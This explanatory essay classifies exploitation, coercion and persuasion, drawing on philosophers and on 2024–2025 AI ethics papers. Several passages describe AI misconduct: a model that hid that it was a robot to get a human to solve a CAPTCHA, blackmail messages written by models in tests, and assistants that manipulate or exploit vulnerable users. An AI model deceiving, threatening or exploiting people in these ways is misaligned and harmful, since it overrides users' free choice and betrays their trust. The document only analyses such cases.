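# Exploitation, coercion and persuasion: three forms of influence, and which of them AI systems use

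## Three ways to influence a decision

Exploitation, coercion and persuasion are three ways in which one party can change what another believes or does. A persuader gives reasons, or works on the other person's feelings and blind spots, in a way that the person could in principle resist. A coercer makes a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. An exploiter takes unfair advantage of a bad position that the other person is already in. The difference often matters a great deal. For example, Kiener notes in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that coerced consent to sex or to a medical procedure is invalid, and that a person who damages property under coercion normally bears less blame, or none. Philosophers and lawyers developed these terms for dealings between people. Researchers now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems converse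 with people, and conversation is one of the main ways in which people influence each other.

### Influence and force

Influence here means changing what someone believes or does through their own decision. Physical force bypasses that decision. Kiener separates physical coercion, which fixes how a body moves (one person pushes another to the floor, or locks them up), from volitional coercion, where a robber says "your money or your life" and the victim hands over the money. The robber's victim still acts, by choosing the less bad of the options the robber left, while someone who falls because of a push does not act at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* attributes much the same distinction to Aquinas, who held that a man dragged along by others does not move voluntarily, but a man who gives in out of fear does.

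Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started the modern debate, wrote only about coercion that works through the will, and most philosophers have followed him. Some object that the line between force and threats is unimportant because both are techniques of a single activity. Police officers give an order and then shackle the person who ignores it, and a prison keeps its inmates in with walls and with penalties for escape. It may hardly matter to the jailer which of the two keeps them in. The distinction matters more for AI, since a program that only produces text can't use physical force and can influence what people do only through what they read and then decide.

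People can also get what they want without using force or influence. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) gives the example of a party that redraws electoral districts and so wins more seats without changing anyone's vote. Like forging a deed, this isn't influence in the sense used here, because it doesn't change anyone's decision, though people do call it manipulation.

### The old man's house

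Suppose a buyer wants an old man's house. Similar houses nearby have sold for about $300,000. The old man is in no hurry to move and thinks it is worth $350,000.

The buyer might go through a list of recent sale prices with the old man, who sees that his figure was too high and sells for $300,000. This is rational persuasion because the facts are relevant, he can check them, and he can object if he thinks his garden makes the comparison unfair.

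Or the buyer might claim that another bidder has looked the house over and will go no higher than $220,000, when no such bidder exists. The buyer's own offer of $240,000 looks generous by comparison, and the old man takes it. This is manipulation by deception. As in the honest approach, the buyer supplies evidence of what the house would fetch and the old man draws a sensible conclusion from it, but here the evidence is made up. Manipulation can also work without lies. The buyer could make the old man feel guilty about keeping four bedrooms to himself while young families have nowhere to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes guilt among ten everyday tactics, along with charm, nagging and exaggeration, though philosophers dispute where exactly manipulation begins.

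A rougher buyer says that unless the old man signs by Friday, the whole town will hear that he stole from the charity he used to run. The old man has lived there for fifty years and could not bear it, so he signs. This is coercion, and it works only because he understands the threat. Refusing would leave him worse off than he was before the buyer called. In most theories, this is what makes a proposal a threat, though the theories differ on which situation to compare refusal with.

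In the last version, the old man needs surgery tomorrow, the hospital requires payment first, and nobody else can produce the cash overnight. The buyer offers $150,000, half of what the house is worth. The old man accepts, and he is right to. The buyer hasn't lied to him or threatened him, and had no part in his illness. If the old man refused, he would be exactly where he was before the offer. Still, most people would say the buyer has treated him badly.

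Exploitation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), is taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when both sides end up better off. The entry takes an example from John Locke, who thought that if anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 merely because he will have to pay it. What makes such a price unfair is disputed.

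The old man decides to sign in all four versions, but they differ in what the buyer acts on to get him to do so. Noggle draws a useful distinction using a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith wants a bed for the night in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses him. He climbs a water tower and makes a scene, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic takes him in. Smith influenced the police by making them believe he was a suicide risk. He influenced the admitting officer by changing the situation so that the officer had no workable alternative to admitting him.

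The sale prices and the invented bidder both try to change what the old man believes. The threat changes what will happen to him if he says no. The half-price offer only adds an option to a situation the buyer did not create. Each method therefore requires something different. To persuade, the buyer needs the old man's attention and some trust. To coerce, he must be able to do harm, or at least seem able to. To exploit, he must find someone in need, by chance or by searching, and have something that person badly wants.

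### The division of April 2024

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) applied this vocabulary to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They considered only text, and therefore only language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text and which companies turn into chatbots.

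They divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion is influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat to someone's bodily integrity. Exploitation is influence "by unjustly taking advantage of an individual's circumstances". Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person can, theoretically, resist. It can be rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and argument, or manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, the mental shortcuts that let people judge quickly and sometimes wrongly. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Under this scheme, the list of sale prices and the invented bidder are both persuasion, the threat is coercion, and the half-price offer is exploitation.

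El-Sayed and colleagues note that some writers use "persuasion" broadly enough to cover threats and even force, while others keep it for honest argument. They chose a middle position, counting manipulation as a form of persuasion. They also admit that manipulation and honest argument are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Later work, such as *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), has adopted the same classification.

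The three main forms also overlap. As an example of exploitation, El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that an AI could exploit users' poor command of a language in order to manipulate them, which makes exploitation look like a means to manipulation rather than an alternative to it. Elsewhere they classify arguments made in a language or jargon that people cannot follow as manipulation posing as rational persuasion. Threats are their central example of coercion, but they also list threats as a manipulative strategy, giving the example of an AI that ends the conversation unless the person does what it asks.

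This untidiness in the scheme matters most when El-Sayed and colleagues write that the exploitative and coercive capabilities of AI "remain largely hypothetical", whereas researchers have documented its persuasive capabilities and the harm they can lead to. They therefore studied persuasion and left out exploitation and physical coercion. To support the claim about persuasion, they cite four earlier works and mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. They offer much less support for the claim about exploitation and coercion. They explain that AI at the time could not physically coerce people because it could not commit violence or credibly threaten it, though advances in robotics might change that. They give no comparable reason for exploitation. They also define coercion in language as forceful,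 threatening verbal tactics, and it is not obvious why a system that writes fluent text would have lacked that capability.

### Tool, product and agent

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, took a different view. The two papers share many authors, and El-Sayed is the first-named author of the chapter on influence. That chapter lists five modes of influence (rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation) and warns that they may overlap. Like the other paper, it says that AI could not yet coerce people physically. But it describes "increasing potential" for psychological coercion with technology that already existed, through blackmail and threats in text and images, and it names finance as a field in which an AI-enabled system could credibly threaten serious harm.

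The chapter is more direct about exploitation, stating that AI systems can influence people in exploitative ways. In its example, an online casino predicts which players are addicted from how often they bet or how much their bet sizes vary. When an addicted player moves the cursor towards the exit, the casino shows a pop-up offering a "free bet".

Strictly speaking, the two works can both be right. The casino example is hypothetical, the blackmail is only a potential, and a capability can exist for some time before anyone documents its use. But part of the disagreement arises because the casino's program picks out the player and times the offer, while the casino takes the money. Whether this is exploitation by AI or by the company that owns the software depends on the AI's role. There are at least three possibilities.

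One person can use an AI system as a tool against another. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of someone who prompts a generative AI to write text that will guilt-trip a chosen target into donating to charity.

A firm can build an AI system to influence its own users. The casino's program is one example. Gabriel and colleagues describe another, a fitness assistant that its developers train to maximise engagement. It plays on users' worries about their bodies and doesn't mention the risks of too much exercise.

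An AI agent can also influence people without being told to. Such an agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and a goal that it pursues over many steps with little supervision. Gabriel and colleagues recount a test in which a model's task required solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and, though nobody had told it to lie, got a human to solve the puzzle under false pretences. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge such cases, in which people are misled and no identifiable human intention explains it.

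The house example can illustrate all three roles. The AI is a tool when the buyer asks a chatbot to draft the letter about the stolen charity money. It is a product when a property company runs a chatbot that talks elderly owners into selling cheaply. It is an agent when the buyer tells it only to get the house for under $200,000, and it finds out about the surgery by itself and times its offer for the evening before. Products and agents can be hard to tell apart, because a firm may not have intended its chatbot's influence. Gabriel and colleagues point out that manipulation can result from a badly specified training objective as well as from a developer's plan.

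The 2024 claim is most plausible for AI agents that threaten or exploit people on their own initiative. It is less plausible when a person uses AI as a tool. El-Sayed and colleagues count it as AI persuasion when a person uses a system's output word for word on someone else. By the same standard, a threatening letter written by a chatbot should count as AI coercion, and chatbots could already write letters in April 2024. The casino's program falls outside their scope unless it works together with a generative model.

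This leaves open whether exploitation, coercion and persuasion are distinct forms of influence, since the same threat or weakness can fall under two of them. It also leaves open which of them AI systems now use, more than two years after the claim, and in which role.

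## How philosophers and social scientists have classified influence

El-Sayed and colleagues present their division of influence into exploitation, coercion and persuasion as "a standard taxonomy". The best-known older division comes from medical ethics and consists of coercion, manipulation and persuasion. Sociologists, psychologists, political scientists and legal philosophers have drawn up other lists, which rarely include exploitation. Much of the disagreement arises because these writers classified influence for different purposes.

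### Consent to treatment

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) asked when a patient has really authorised a treatment. In the theory they developed with Nancy King, people act autonomously if they act intentionally, understand what they are doing and are not under someone else's control. To apply the last condition, they classify influences by how much each one controls the person. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, describes this classification as a continuum from controlling to non-controlling. Coercion, an intentional threat of harm that the person can't resist, is at the controlling end. Persuasion, in which someone comes to believe something because of the reasons another person gives, is at the other end, and manipulation is everything in between.

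*Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare* illustrates the scheme with a woman deciding whether to have breast reconstruction. If her partner threatens to leave her unless she has the operation, he coerces her. If he reminds her how much her appearance matters to her and she agrees that she would feel more at ease, he persuades her. If he throws away the leaflet about complications before she can read it, he manipulates her. Faden and Beauchamp use a subjective criterion of resistibility, so the same threat could coerce a woman who finds it irresistible but not one who can resist it.

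Manipulation is by far the largest category. Faden and Beauchamp divide it into manipulation of options, manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. According to Blumenthal-Barby's *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), their category includes lying, slanting the facts, flattery, guilt and subliminal suggestion, but also incentives, ordinary offers and any threat that the person could resist. For Faden and Beauchamp, some of these leave a person's autonomy intact, depending on how hard the person finds the influence to resist and how much it interferes with their understanding.

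Blumenthal-Barby thinks the category is far too wide. It includes a professor who gives extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a bad day. She also thinks both tests for autonomy fail. Resistibility is irrelevant when the person doesn't notice the influence, as with a concealed option or a subconscious cue. The test of understanding would count too many people as lacking autonomy. She borrows an example from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor, the explorer Martin Frobisher, who shipped home fool's gold thinking it was real. Frobisher badly misunderstood what he was doing, but he was still autonomous.

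Her own scheme drops the word "manipulation" and has five categories: reason and argument, influence that bypasses reason, influence that counters reason, omission, and force or severe threats. Telling people that 86% of the population wear seat belts may bypass reason if it primes them to buckle up without noticing. When a boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers, the pressure staff feel counters reason. She admits that the categories overlap, since money for joining a weight-loss programme gives people a reason to join and also works on desire. She argues that bioethicists have relied too heavily on the labels, because the name of an influence doesn't settle whether it is wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues cite her as dividing manipulation into reason-bypassing and reason-countering kinds, though she introduced those terms to replace "manipulation".

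Cases at the non-controlling end of the scale can also be hard to classify. Fleisje draws on about 200 video-recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital, ten of which involved a patient who was reluctant to follow the doctor's advice. One man, who needed an operation for kidney stones, wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle of a spinal block. The doctor asked about his fears and argued for the spinal block until the man hesitantly agreed, though he apparently still preferred the general anaesthetic. Faden and Beauchamp could not easily call this persuasion, because he hadn't come to share the doctor's view. It wasn't coercion either, and it seems harsh to call the doctor a manipulator. Fleisje uses "persuade" for this kind of case and "convince" for a cancer patient who changed her mind about which drug she wanted after hearing more about the side effects.

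### Rewards, threats and standing

The sociologist Talcott Parsons studied the much more general question of how a society gets its members to cooperate. In "On the Concept of Influence" (1963), he classified methods by whether they act on someone's situation or intentions, and by whether the sanction is positive or negative. Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to work on Christmas Day. Offering her extra pay is inducement, a positive change to her situation, while threatening to dismiss her is deterrence, a negative one. Her manager could instead act on her intentions by giving her reasons to think she would like the quiet shift, which is persuasion, or by reminding her that good nurses don't leave patients without care. Parsons called this last method the activation of commitments, and he counted it as negative because refusing would leave her feeling that she had done wrong.

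Parsons matched each of these to a medium that works rather like money. Money itself goes with inducement, political power with deterrence, value commitments with appeals to duty, and "influence" with persuasion. By influence he meant the standing that leads others to take someone's word without checking it, which is a much narrower sense than most authors use. In *Algunas Reflexiones sobre la Importancia de la Fuerza en la Sociedad*, the Spanish translation of an essay on physical force, Parsons remarks that recent social scientists had barely attempted a general theory of force. But he thought force was only one of the things that held a social order together.

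In Parsons's scheme, the half-price offer for the old man's house and a fair wage are both inducements. Parsons was classifying ways of getting people to comply, and an offer can get someone to comply whether or not its terms are fair.

"The Bases of Social Power" (1959), by the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, lists five reasons why people may give in to someone. They may believe that the other person can reward them (reward power), can punish them (coercive power), has a right to give them orders (legitimate power) or knows more than they do (expert power), or they may identify with that person and want to be like them (referent power). A client who follows a lawyer's advice is responding to expert power. Raven later added a sixth base, information, for cases where the content of a message influences people regardless of who delivers it.

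They built this list for research on groups, and it led to testable predictions. For example, they expected compliance based on punishment to last only while people think they can be observed. It isn't a list of techniques, though. A doctor's instruction may draw on both expert and legitimate power, and a con man posing as a doctor can have both as long as his patients believe in him.

### The reason for complying

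Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticized studies of politics in American communities for using "power" and "influence" almost interchangeably and neglecting force and authority. They also thought researchers who studied only open decisions missed how the powerful keep awkward issues off the agenda by shaping a community's values, myths and institutions. They distinguished power, influence, force and authority mainly by why one person goes along with another.

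Bachrach and Baratz distinguish power, authority and force with the example of a sentry who points his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt or be shot. If the man halts because he fears the bullet, the sentry has exercised power. If he halts because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry has authority. If he charges the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force, because the man did not comply. They add an odd case in which the man ignores the order because he wants to die. They say that this man has power over the sentry, who would face dishonour and prison for not shooting.

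On this account, a threat gives someone power only if the person threatened understands the demand, regards the threatened sanction as a real loss, cares more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believes the threat is serious. An armed sentry who shouts an order at a deaf man has no power over him at that moment, because the man does not understand the demand.

Bachrach and Baratz also use "influence" narrowly, to mean getting someone to change course without a threat of severe loss. If the person finds the demand reasonable by their own values, it is authority instead. A young man who obeys his rich uncle out of admiration is under the uncle's influence, but if he obeys to protect his inheritance, the uncle has power over him. Bachrach and Baratz accept that the young man himself may not know which it is.

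Their longest example is a Southern town whose white residents obey a federal court's order to desegregate. Officials fear contempt charges and businessmen fear a boycott (power). Moderates find the ruling reasonable, or at least accept the court's procedure (authority). Others follow the people they most respect (influence), and the mass of residents go along with little awareness that they are complying (manipulation). All five groups comply, so an observer can identify the kind of influence only from each group's reasons.

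Manipulation doesn't fit well into Bachrach and Baratz's classification. They treat it as a kind of force, because people who don't know that someone is making a demand of them can't choose whether to comply. They write that it involves a conflict of values, but in their table of the Southern town they mark it as involving none. The inconsistency is understandable, because it is hard to say whether residents who have hardly noticed the issue are in conflict with anyone over it.

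### Forced consent

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg classified forms of influence for use in criminal law. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he asked when consent is invalid because someone forced it. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, lists the techniques he identified for getting people to act, from the most forceful to the least. He classified them by what they do to a person's options.

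Compulsion makes an alternative impossible, as a locked door does. Coercion leaves the alternative physically open but attaches consequences so bad that the person can't reasonably choose it. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* applies the distinction to treatment: a patient whom staff hold down doesn't consent at all, whereas a coerced patient does consent, though the pressure may make that consent invalid. Some cases involve both, as when soldiers drive a prisoner forward with bayonets, pushing his body while he also decides to walk. Weaker forms of pressure leave a person freer than coercion does, and simple requests and enticements, such as an attractive job offer in another city, leave a person freest.

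Feinberg ranked techniques by force and put persuasion and manipulation on the same step. That would be strange in a theory of manipulation, but it was reasonable in his ranking because he dealt with consent based on false beliefs in a separate chapter.

Exploitation comes up in this discussion, but not as a step on the range. If one person coerces a victim and another knowingly exploits the situation, the second shares the guilt. Illness and poverty, however, do not normally invalidate consent unless the other party wrongfully caused them. The old man's surgery would therefore not be enough to invalidate the sale of his house. The half-price offer itself is harder to classify. Kiener explains that Feinberg thought even an offer is coercive if the person must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

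### Making use of a weakness

Allen Wood's chapter "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation" (2014) distinguishes exploitation from coercion and manipulation. Roughly, coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, manipulation bypasses or corrupts their decision-making, and exploitation uses their vulnerability for someone else's ends. Wood wanted all three words to describe facts, because if "exploitation" simply means wrongful use, calling a contract exploitative can't be a reason for thinking it wrong.

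Wood had defended the same idea of exploitation much earlier, in *Exploitation* (1995). He argues there that to exploit people is to use them or their capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that this is not wrong by definition. It typically seems wrong because we think it shameful to treat someone like that and degrading to undergo it. He applies the account to wage labour and surrogate motherhood. The 2024 division's definition differs in requiring the advantage to be unjust.

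If Wood is right, exploitation need not involve influence. A newspaper that prints photographs of a family weeping at a funeral uses their grief without getting them to decide anything. Exploitation involves influence only when the exploiter needs the other person to agree to something, as the buyer needs the old man's signature.

The table below sorts the forms of influence by what they change. Most of these authors did not use these columns, and a few entries could reasonably go elsewhere.

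| Scheme | Built for | Changes the target's options | Changes the target's beliefs | Changes neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Informed consent | Coercion; manipulation of options | Persuasion; manipulation of information | Psychological manipulation through guilt or flattery |
| Parsons | Social order | Inducement; deterrence | Persuasion | Activation of commitments |
| French and Raven | Research on groups | Reward and coercive power | Expert power | Legitimate and referent power |
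| Bachrach and Baratz | Political power | Power; force | Manipulation of values and myths | Authority; influence |
| Feinberg | Validity of consent in law | Compulsion; coercion; enticement | Persuasion and manipulation | Simple request |
| Wood | Moral argument | Coercion | Manipulation | Exploitation |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Reducing harm from AI persuasion | Coercion | Rational persuasion; manipulation | Exploitation |

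Threats are in the same column throughout, whatever they are called. Exploitation appears only in the last two rows, and it is in the last column because the weakness exists before the exploiter arrives. The half-price offer adds an option, as any buyer's offer does, but it differs from other offers because of the old man's need and the unfair price. So "exploitation" describes what someone took advantage of, while the other labels describe how they got another person to act.

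### Where the "standard" division came from

Faden and Beauchamp's three forms are standard, at least in bioethics. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* calls them the predominant typology in the field. *Blurred lines* takes the same three from a textbook that Beauchamp wrote with James Childress, and uses them to classify home-care workers' coaxing and sweet-talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people often describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes manipulation in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. AI researchers were also using this vocabulary before 2024. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, name persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion. None of these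 lists includes exploitation.

Even authors who share the three terms draw the boundaries between them differently to suit their purpose. Woskie and Roseman (2025), in *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, call Faden, Beauchamp and King's scheme "a standard typology", but point out that United Nations agencies count financial incentives and misinformation as coercion when a woman agrees to sterilisation. Faden and Beauchamp would call most such cases manipulation. The agencies want to protect women from an irreversible operation they did not freely choose, and a broad definition of coercion is safer for that purpose.

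El-Sayed and colleagues cite two works for their version of the division. One is Faden and Beauchamp's book, which covers the subject in a chapter called "Coercion, Manipulation, and Persuasion" and doesn't mention exploitation in any chapter or section heading. The other is a 1985 chapter on persuasion and manipulation by the philosopher Rom Harré. Their definition of exploitation comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the subject. They also cite Wood's chapter, for the "irresistible incentives" in their definition of coercion. They appear to have created the division themselves by moving manipulation under persuasion and making exploitation the third category.

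Listing coercion and exploitation together has some precedent. *Coercion, Exploitation, and Undue Inducement* (Phillips, 2023) treats them as related problems in research on human subjects. But it lists them as ethical concerns about how researchers treat participants, and such concerns needn't all be kinds of influence.

Faden and Beauchamp would count the half-price offer as manipulation of options, because it alters the old man's choices without threatening him. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, which makes offers harder to classify. Unfair offers count as exploitation, but the professor's offer of extra credit is less clear. Students can resist it, so it should be persuasion, but it is rational persuasion only if an offer counts as a reason.

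The change also matters for the 2024 claim that persuasion was the only documented form of AI influence. Under the 2024 division, the online casino's "free bet" best fits exploitation. Faden and Beauchamp would probably have called it manipulation, which the 2024 division counts as persuasion.

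## Coercion: threats, irresistible offers and blackmail

Most people who classify influence count a serious threat as coercion. They agree much less on whether very large rewards, or threats to do something lawful, are coercive. Most arguments about these cases respond to the conditions for coercion that Robert Nozick set out in 1969.

### Nozick's conditions

According to a simplified account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P coerces Q out of doing an act A if and only if six conditions hold. For example, P could be a robber who stops a woman, Q, in an alley, and A could be keeping her wallet.

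1. P aims to keep Q from doing A. The robber wants the woman not to keep her wallet.
2. P communicates a claim to Q. He says he will shoot her unless she hands it over.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it. She would rather lose the wallet than keep it and get shot.
4. Q finds the claim credible. She can see the gun.
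5. Q does not do A. She hands over the wallet.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make the consequence less likely. She does it so that he won't shoot.

These conditions exclude some cases that resemble coercion. Suppose a gunman shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" at Q, who notices a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning and stands still. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, uses this case to explain why Nozick required Q to know about the threat. In a robbery Kiener describes, the victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber, so the sixth condition isn't met. Nozick also denied that "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" is coercive, apparently because someone who talks and isn't heard is no worse off than someone who keeps quiet.

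The first condition is too strong as it stands. The robber might have bet a friend that the woman will refuse, and fully intend to shoot her if she does. He would then hope she keeps the wallet, but if she gave it up out of fear, he would still have coerced her. Nozick dealt with cases like this by requiring that part of P's reason for choosing the consequence be that it makes A worse for Q.

This change also helps separate threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing only to frighten them, he is threatening them. If he would prefer to close once there is a union, and just wants them to know, he is warning them. The case is less clear if he would prefer to close but announces it to swing the vote.

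### Baselines and the slave case

The third condition has a bigger problem. A robber who says "your money or your life" attaches a bad outcome to keeping the money, but so does a drug company that sells a life-saving medicine and won't give it away. Any proposal of the form "I will do this if and only if you do that" has the same structure. To tell threats from offers, we need a baseline situation to compare the proposal with.

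A proposal sets out what P will do if Q agrees and what P will do if Q refuses. It is a threat if whichever of these Q likes less is worse for Q than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. The robber is making a threat because he will shoot the woman if she keeps her wallet, and normally nobody would shoot her for that. A travel agent who will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays is making an offer, because customers don't normally get free holidays.

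Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and he gave an example in which the two differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, the slave loses nothing by refusing, since he would have been beaten anyway, and he gains by agreeing, so the owner has made an offer. Compared with what ought to happen, which is that nobody beats him or owns him, refusing leaves the slave far worse off, so the owner has made a threat. If only threats coerce, using what usually happens as the baseline implies that the owner doesn't coerce the slave, which is hard to believe.

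Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the owner is threatening him. But this rule doesn't always select the moral baseline. Suppose a dealer who has always sold an addict his dose for $20 now says that the addict must also do him an unpleasant favour. The moral baseline is presumably that the dealer sells him nothing, but the addict would rather carry on as usual, so Nozick uses the expected baseline and again finds a threat. The handout questions this, because a shop that raises the price of its bread may be making a bad offer but surely isn't threatening anyone. The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed relying on the recipient's preferences in every case. But everybody would prefer free electricity, so on his view a power company would be threatening its customers whenever it said it would cut off people who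 didn't pay.

Harry Frankfurt also thought that price rises were a problem for the expected baseline. In 1973 he suggested comparing the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, calls this the subtraction baseline. The woman would walk home with her wallet if the robber weren't there, so he has made a threat. The shop has made an offer even at the higher price, because its customers would have no bread from it at all if it didn't exist. These answers seem right, but the slave case is harder because the answer depends on how much we subtract. The owner has made an offer if we subtract only his new proposal, since the beating would remain, but a threat if we subtract him altogether, since there would then be no beating.

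Frankfurt added that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has that person in his power. He has this power only if the person can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and is asked for something unfair in return. A dealer who will supply a desperate addict only if the addict beats somebody up meets all three requirements. A robber has no such power over a victim wearing magic seven-league boots, because she can leave instantly. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) objects to the requirement of unfairness. He borrows the example of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and his demand is just, but he still seems to be making a coercive threat.

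In *Coercion* (1987), now the standard starting point, Alan Wertheimer judges proposals against a moral baseline, which is how well off the recipient ought to be. A proposal coerces her only if it meets two conditions. First, the proposer will leave her below that baseline if she refuses, typically by violating her rights. Second, she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. Kiener illustrates the first condition with two employers. One who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" proposes something illegitimate, but one who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not. The second condition depends on the demand as well as the threat. Someone may be entitled to damage a car to save their own arm, but not to kill a person to save their flowers.

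One problem with the moral baseline is that two people who agree on all the facts about a proposal can disagree about whether it is coercive, because they disagree about what people owe each other. Zimmerman thought this distorted the old argument about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. Socialists and defenders of the market both think they are arguing about freedom, but if coercion is a moral concept, they must first settle whether capitalism is just. By then, he says, nobody would care whether the workers were coerced. The moral baseline also implies that a police officer who is fully entitled to say "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce the gunman, yet he seems to coerce him just as a robber coerces a victim.

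People disagree partly because they use the word "coercion" for different purposes. A threat to break someone's window may be serious enough to count as wrongful interference. But it wouldn't excuse the victim for killing somebody, and Kiener notes that it might not invalidate a contract the victim signed, because the victim could refuse and claim compensation for the window. For reasons like these, the legal theorist Mitchell Berman doubts that a single definition can serve every purpose.

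### The power behind the threat

Nozick, Frankfurt and Wertheimer concentrate on how a proposal changes the recipient's situation. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that this leaves out the coercer's power to enforce threats, which is what makes them work. In an earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he picked out the conditions in Nozick's account that concern only the coercer. He found that a bookseller who raises his prices or a child with a water pistol might meet them as well as an armed robber does, though only the robber, who has a real gun, can coerce anybody.

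Anderson wants to revive an older view, on which imprisonment is a central example of coercion. On this view, a coercer has the power to stop someone from doing a wide range of things, for example by killing them, injuring them, locking them up or depriving them of food and shelter. He may use this power directly or threaten to use it. Victims say "I had no choice" because he can make one action necessary by preventing nearly every alternative. A law against murder therefore counts as coercive even if it changes nobody's behaviour, as would happen if the people who obey it would never have killed anyone and the rest aren't deterred.

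Bluffs are a problem for Anderson. A robber with a good imitation gun can't shoot anyone, but he seems to coerce his victims. Anderson replies that the bluffer is a free rider who relies on what other gunmen have done to people who defied them, and that if too many robbers bluffed, people would stop believing them. This convincingly explains why bluffs work, but it means Anderson must concede that a particular coercer may need no enforcement power of his own, provided he resembles people who have it.

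El-Sayed and colleagues argued in 2024 that coercion by AI was largely hypothetical, partly because AI could not commit violence. On Nozick's account, that inability doesn't matter as long as the victim believes the threat, and a frightening message from an unknown sender may well be believable. It matters more on Anderson's account, though he also considers other powers, such as the relatively new power to exclude someone from banking, credit and payment services, which could severely limit what that person can do.

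Philosophers also disagree about threats that fail. If the woman in the alley walks off, Nozick's fifth condition isn't met, so the robber has only attempted coercion. Most philosophers agree with Nozick. His view suits questions about blame and consent, because a victim who didn't give in has done nothing that needs an excuse. But whether she gives in may depend on her mood, and the robber behaves the same either way. Anderson therefore thinks that a threat can be coercion even if it fails, unless the target has neutralised the coercer's power. Others call the attempt "coercive" and reserve "coercion" for threats that succeed. The choice of definition determines whether a blackmail message that an AI model writes in a test, and that nobody obeys, counts as coercion. Someone studying what the model is inclined to do should count the attempt, though someone measuring harm has more reason to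 wait for the result.

### Irresistible offers

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of coercion refers to "irresistible incentives", and a reward can be an incentive just as a threat can. Taken literally, the definition supports a short argument:

1. Influencing someone through an incentive that they can't resist is coercion.
2. Some offers are incentives that people can't resist.
3. Therefore, some offers coerce.

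The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Which premise they should reject depends on what "can't resist" means.

Frankfurt took irresistibility literally. He thought a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire so strong that the victim will act on it whether or not she thinks it reasonable to do so. For example, a person with a pathological terror of bees might do anything to avoid a sting, even while recognising that the sting would be the lesser evil. Frankfurt accepted that offers can have the same effect. A man who hates his own craving for fame may be unable to decline an offer that would make him famous. If "can't resist" means this, the second premise is true, but probably of few offers. The first premise, taken as a definition of coercion, would then leave out many ordinary robberies, because a victim who calmly decides that her life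 is worth more than her wallet isn't acting on an irresistible desire.

People more often call an offer irresistible when it would be foolish to refuse it. Many offers are irresistible in this sense, but not all of them are coercive. If a collector offers a widow two million dollars for a painting she was about to throw away, she would be foolish to refuse, but he hasn't coerced her. So a coercive offer must have some further feature.

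Feinberg's further feature is that refusing would have an unacceptable consequence. In his best-known example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for an operation that will save a poor woman's child, on condition that she sleeps with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill and hasn't threatened to do anything, but if the mother refuses, the child will die. The widow, by contrast, can refuse and be no worse off than before. Feinberg measures the pressure by how the person sees her options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he therefore has to say that threatening to pat someone on the back can coerce them if they dread being patted.

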